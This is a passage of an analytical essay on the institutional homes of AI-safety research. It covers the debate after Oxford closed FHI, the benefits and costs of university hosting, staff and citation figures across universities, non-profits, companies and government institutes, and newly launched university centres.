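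Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly. He couldn't think of another institute in a similar position that had stayed independent as long as FHI. He had seen others give in to pressure and run out of good ideas, and he thought FHI's fate was much better than the path CSER and CFI had taken. On this view, many of FHI's quarrels were a side effect of its independence, because anyone who resists that much pressure will make visible mistakes.

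Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that people were confusing intellectual independence with a refusal to follow the host university's procedures, and that FHI could have followed them and kept its independence. He thought a group with strange ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways. Needless quarrels also made FHI's independence harder to defend, because they used up goodwill it needed for more important disputes.

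Habryka's argument depends on research at the Cambridge centres having suffered because they cooperated with their university, but he gave no examples in the discussion. He did mention an old write-up of his views on CSER, parts of which he no longer agreed with. CSER's variety of subjects probably owed more to its board of professors than to this cooperation. AI:FAR continued to study advanced AI inside CFI, so cooperating with Cambridge did not prevent that kind of research.

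He has a stronger point about temperament. Ó hÉigeartaigh believes that Bostrom's stubbornness both protected FHI's research and caused trouble with administrators. A director could in principle defend research without resisting administrators on other matters, but one who readily gives way over risk assessments may also give way over research. Finding out would require comparing many directors, which nobody seems to have done.

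The dates support Ó hÉigeartaigh, since FHI evidently did some of its boldest work while it was cooperating with the faculty. His monthly meetings with the faculty's administrator began after he arrived in 2011. In the next four years FHI hired its first two technical AI-safety researchers, and Bostrom finished *Superintelligence*.

But Ó hÉigeartaigh is judging the results of his own work, from a time when FHI was small. His distinction also doesn't hold for hiring. A faculty may see a rule about academic credentials as routine procedure, but the rule affects what an institute can study.

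Ó hÉigeartaigh still has the better argument about everything except hiring. After reading the reply and talking privately to other people from FHI, Habryka partly agreed with him, writing that a lack of empathy and practicality towards the university had harmed both sides. But he still thought that he and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw the world very differently.

### What a university supplies

Bostrom made his case for Oxford in a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints. He complained about the meetings, emails and rules, but wrote that the university's inefficiency leaves hiding places "for fragile weeds to bloom". He joked that FHI's researchers could wear their superhero costumes among scholars in gowns without anyone laughing at them.

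The joke describes a real benefit. Academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear discipline, and Sandberg says FHI began with none of these. Oxford's name partly made up for this. One participant in the forum discussion thought FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige and would eventually add more to it than it had gained. Others doubted that a philosophy faculty would see it that way, because people can be influential without impressing philosophers.

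Oxford's name probably helped with governments too. Sandberg lists eight FHI researchers whom the British Parliament invited to present their work, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology. But the subject had become more urgent by then, especially during the pandemic, so Oxford's name doesn't explain all of this interest. Former fellows of GovAI, which is not part of a university, have also found jobs in government.

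Doctoral students are harder to replace, because a non-profit can't award a doctorate. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) announced up to $200,000 for students and computing at David Krueger's new AI-safety lab in Cambridge. The fund expected an academic lab to attract promising young researchers and influence senior ones. Universities have some competition, notably from MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Its fellows don't get a degree, but many publish papers.

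A permanent academic post lets someone spend ten years on a difficult problem, as Stuart Russell has at CHAI. Most staff at these centres never had such a post. In the forum discussion, the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that the short contracts FHI liked may suit young researchers, but that an established academic with a family is unlikely to leave a permanent job for one. A centre that offers only short contracts therefore loses one of the main advantages of being at a university.

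Universities are also supposed to keep researchers at a distance from AI companies. Oxford refused to let Allan Dafoe work for DeepMind while keeping his university post, but Cambridge allowed Henry Shevlin to do so. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compares company and university research, notes that experts constantly move between companies and universities. A professor with a permanent post can criticise a company with little risk to their job, but a postdoc who hopes to work there next year may be more careful.

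### What it charges

Administrators often deal with most of the bureaucracy that researchers complain about. The administrator who handled FHI's 308-email grant confirmed the number after the closure. They wrote that the sacrifices FHI's administrators made had terrible consequences for their health, families and sometimes careers, and warned others not to copy them. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed, and gave the culture of overwork as one of his reasons for leaving.

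University pay and hiring rules are a particular problem for AI research, because companies want the same engineers. FHI lost a chance to expand its pandemic forecasts partly because it wanted to hire software engineers from outside the university. Philosophers have fewer well-paid alternatives, so these rules do less damage to a centre that mostly employs them.

Universities also reward publication in recognised journals and conferences, which affects what people choose to study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that almost half the ethics papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, were about privacy. At FAccT and AIES, which specialise in AI's effects on society, ethics papers also covered governance, public participation and accountability, which papers at machine-learning conferences rarely address. A computer scientist who needs NeurIPS papers for promotion therefore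 has a reason to work on privacy instead of accountability.

The same study found that "agent foundations", the most theoretical kind of safety research and the kind universities should be best at protecting, fell from 17.6% of published safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Theory may have stayed small while research on language models grew enormously. The 2020 figure probably rests on very few papers, because the percentages for that year match a total of 34, of which six were theoretical. Six papers would also be about 0.6% of the 2025 total if that total was close to a thousand.

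Computing power is the most obvious thing universities lack. Even with a post at Cambridge, Krueger needed an outside fund to help pay for computing power. If we assume a high-end chip rents for $2 an hour, the entire $200,000 would pay for about 11 chips for a year and leave nothing for students. Companies train their largest models on many thousands of chips. A university group can still study smaller models or work on theory, but it can't build a system like the ones that worry it most.

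### Where do AI-safety researchers work now?

How much of the field is in universities depends on whether one counts people or organisations. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security. About half the participants held academic positions, and over a quarter did research in industry. Academics may be more willing than company researchers to answer a survey, so the sample may overrepresent them.

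A September 2025 list of AI-safety organisations estimates their full-time staff at about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. University groups account for about a sixth of the total. The list gives CFI 25 people, CHAI ten and CSER three, which together make up about 3% of the total. A CHAI researcher objected that CHAI had about 18 technical staff working on safety, while a CFI researcher thought that perhaps only a quarter of CFI's 25 should count. With both corrections, the three surviving centres have about 27 people, or about 2.5% of the total.

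The survey and the list are compatible if most academics who work on AI safety do so in ordinary departments. Evidence from conferences suggests that many do. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS). Of 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be checked, only 150 had a known link to a safety organisation, a major AI company or a specialist funder. A language model sorted the papers and will have missed some links, but probably too few to change the result. Researchers no longer need a centre like FHI to publish on AI safety.

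Companies have much more influence than their number of papers suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares 1,527 papers on generative AI by company researchers with 3,578 by academics, all published from January 2020 to March 2025. The company papers had 119,845 citations, about 78 each, while the academic papers had 78,858, about 22 each. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than the leading universities. Citations don't measure quality, and everyone who studies a company's model has a reason to cite the company, but the gap is still very large.

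### What are the alternatives?

A group that wanted to study AI risk in 2026 could choose between these kinds of host:

| Host | Who approves a new job | Where the money usually comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Faculty, department or school | Grants, gifts and sometimes student fees | Slow hiring and little control over it |
| Independent non-profit | Its own managers | Philanthropy | Often depends on one funder |
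| Company research team | The company | Sales and investors | Commercial interest |
| Government institute | The government | Taxes | Political change |
| University centre with an outside charity | The university or the charity, depending on the job | Grants and gifts to both | Both may depend on the same donor |

An independent non-profit can hire quickly, as GovAI has, but leaving a university doesn't make it financially independent. In the same collection of conference papers, 120 acknowledged money from Open Philanthropy and ten from the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most often acknowledged philanthropic funder. If Open Philanthropy lost interest in a subject, non-profits would have to look for money in a field with few other large donors. A non-profit may also end a line of research itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on agent foundations for many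 years, ended that research in 2024, the year Oxford closed FHI, and turned to public advocacy.

Company teams have the computing power and can work on the newest models before anyone else. They also share some of this with outsiders. Google DeepMind's researchers worked on 107 of the safety papers in the conference collection but led only 42. But a company has little reason to publish a result that makes its own product look dangerous. Managers can also move a team to more profitable work, which a university can't easily do to a professor.

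*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* describes academics as often developing the basic ideas and companies as refining them. One of its examples, the transformer design behind today's language models, is an odd choice because researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. Companies can evidently do fundamental research too, at least when it might be useful to them.

Government institutes can spend public money on work that no donor or company wants to fund. The British AI Security Institute had about 75 people working on AI safety in 2025, according to the list of organisations, nearly three times the corrected total for CFI, CHAI and CSER. But the government of the day decides what such an institute is for. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name may not have changed the research, but it shows how easily a new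 administration can change an institute's priorities. A professor with a permanent post is much less exposed to a change of government.

A university centre may work with an outside charity so that it can spend money faster while keeping its academic posts. The charity can pay for assistants, events or offices, while the university employs the academics and admits students. In 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund announced $6,917 for a research assistant to help Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin with a CSER project on the lessons of COVID-19. A grant that small might not be worth the effort if receiving it required hundreds of emails.

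GPI used this arrangement on a larger scale. Early in 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for its running costs, all of it through the charity Effective Ventures. The money it recommended that October went through both the charity and Oxford. Much of GPI's money therefore didn't have to pass through the philosophy faculty, though it still came from the same donor.

The arrangement works best when the university employs a few permanent academics and the charity can employ everyone else. It would have been a bad fit for FHI, because its researchers wanted to be Oxford employees, but CHAI is already fairly close to it.

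### The new university centres

Universities are still opening centres for AI safety, though the new ones work on more practical subjects than FHI did. Newcastle University's *The Centre for AI Safety* describes a centre that studies systems that make their own decisions, such as those used in hospitals, factories and self-driving cars. The centre's leaders come from several faculties, which should help it hire people from different disciplines.

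The University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with an outside partner, the Global Center on AI Governance, which is run by CFI's Rachel Adams (UCT, October 2025). Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory rather than a university, planned to open a centre in 2026 with one unit studying deliberate attacks on AI and another studying accidental harm.

The clearest break with FHI's model is in London. Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership* (2026) announced a joint laboratory for research on AI's safety, reliability and effects on society. Thomson Reuters sells information and software to lawyers and other professionals, so it has a commercial interest in AI that doesn't make things up. The partnership should give the researchers realistic problems to work on, but the company has less reason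 to pay for research on human extinction. Imperial will need to renew the five-year partnership or find other money by 2031.
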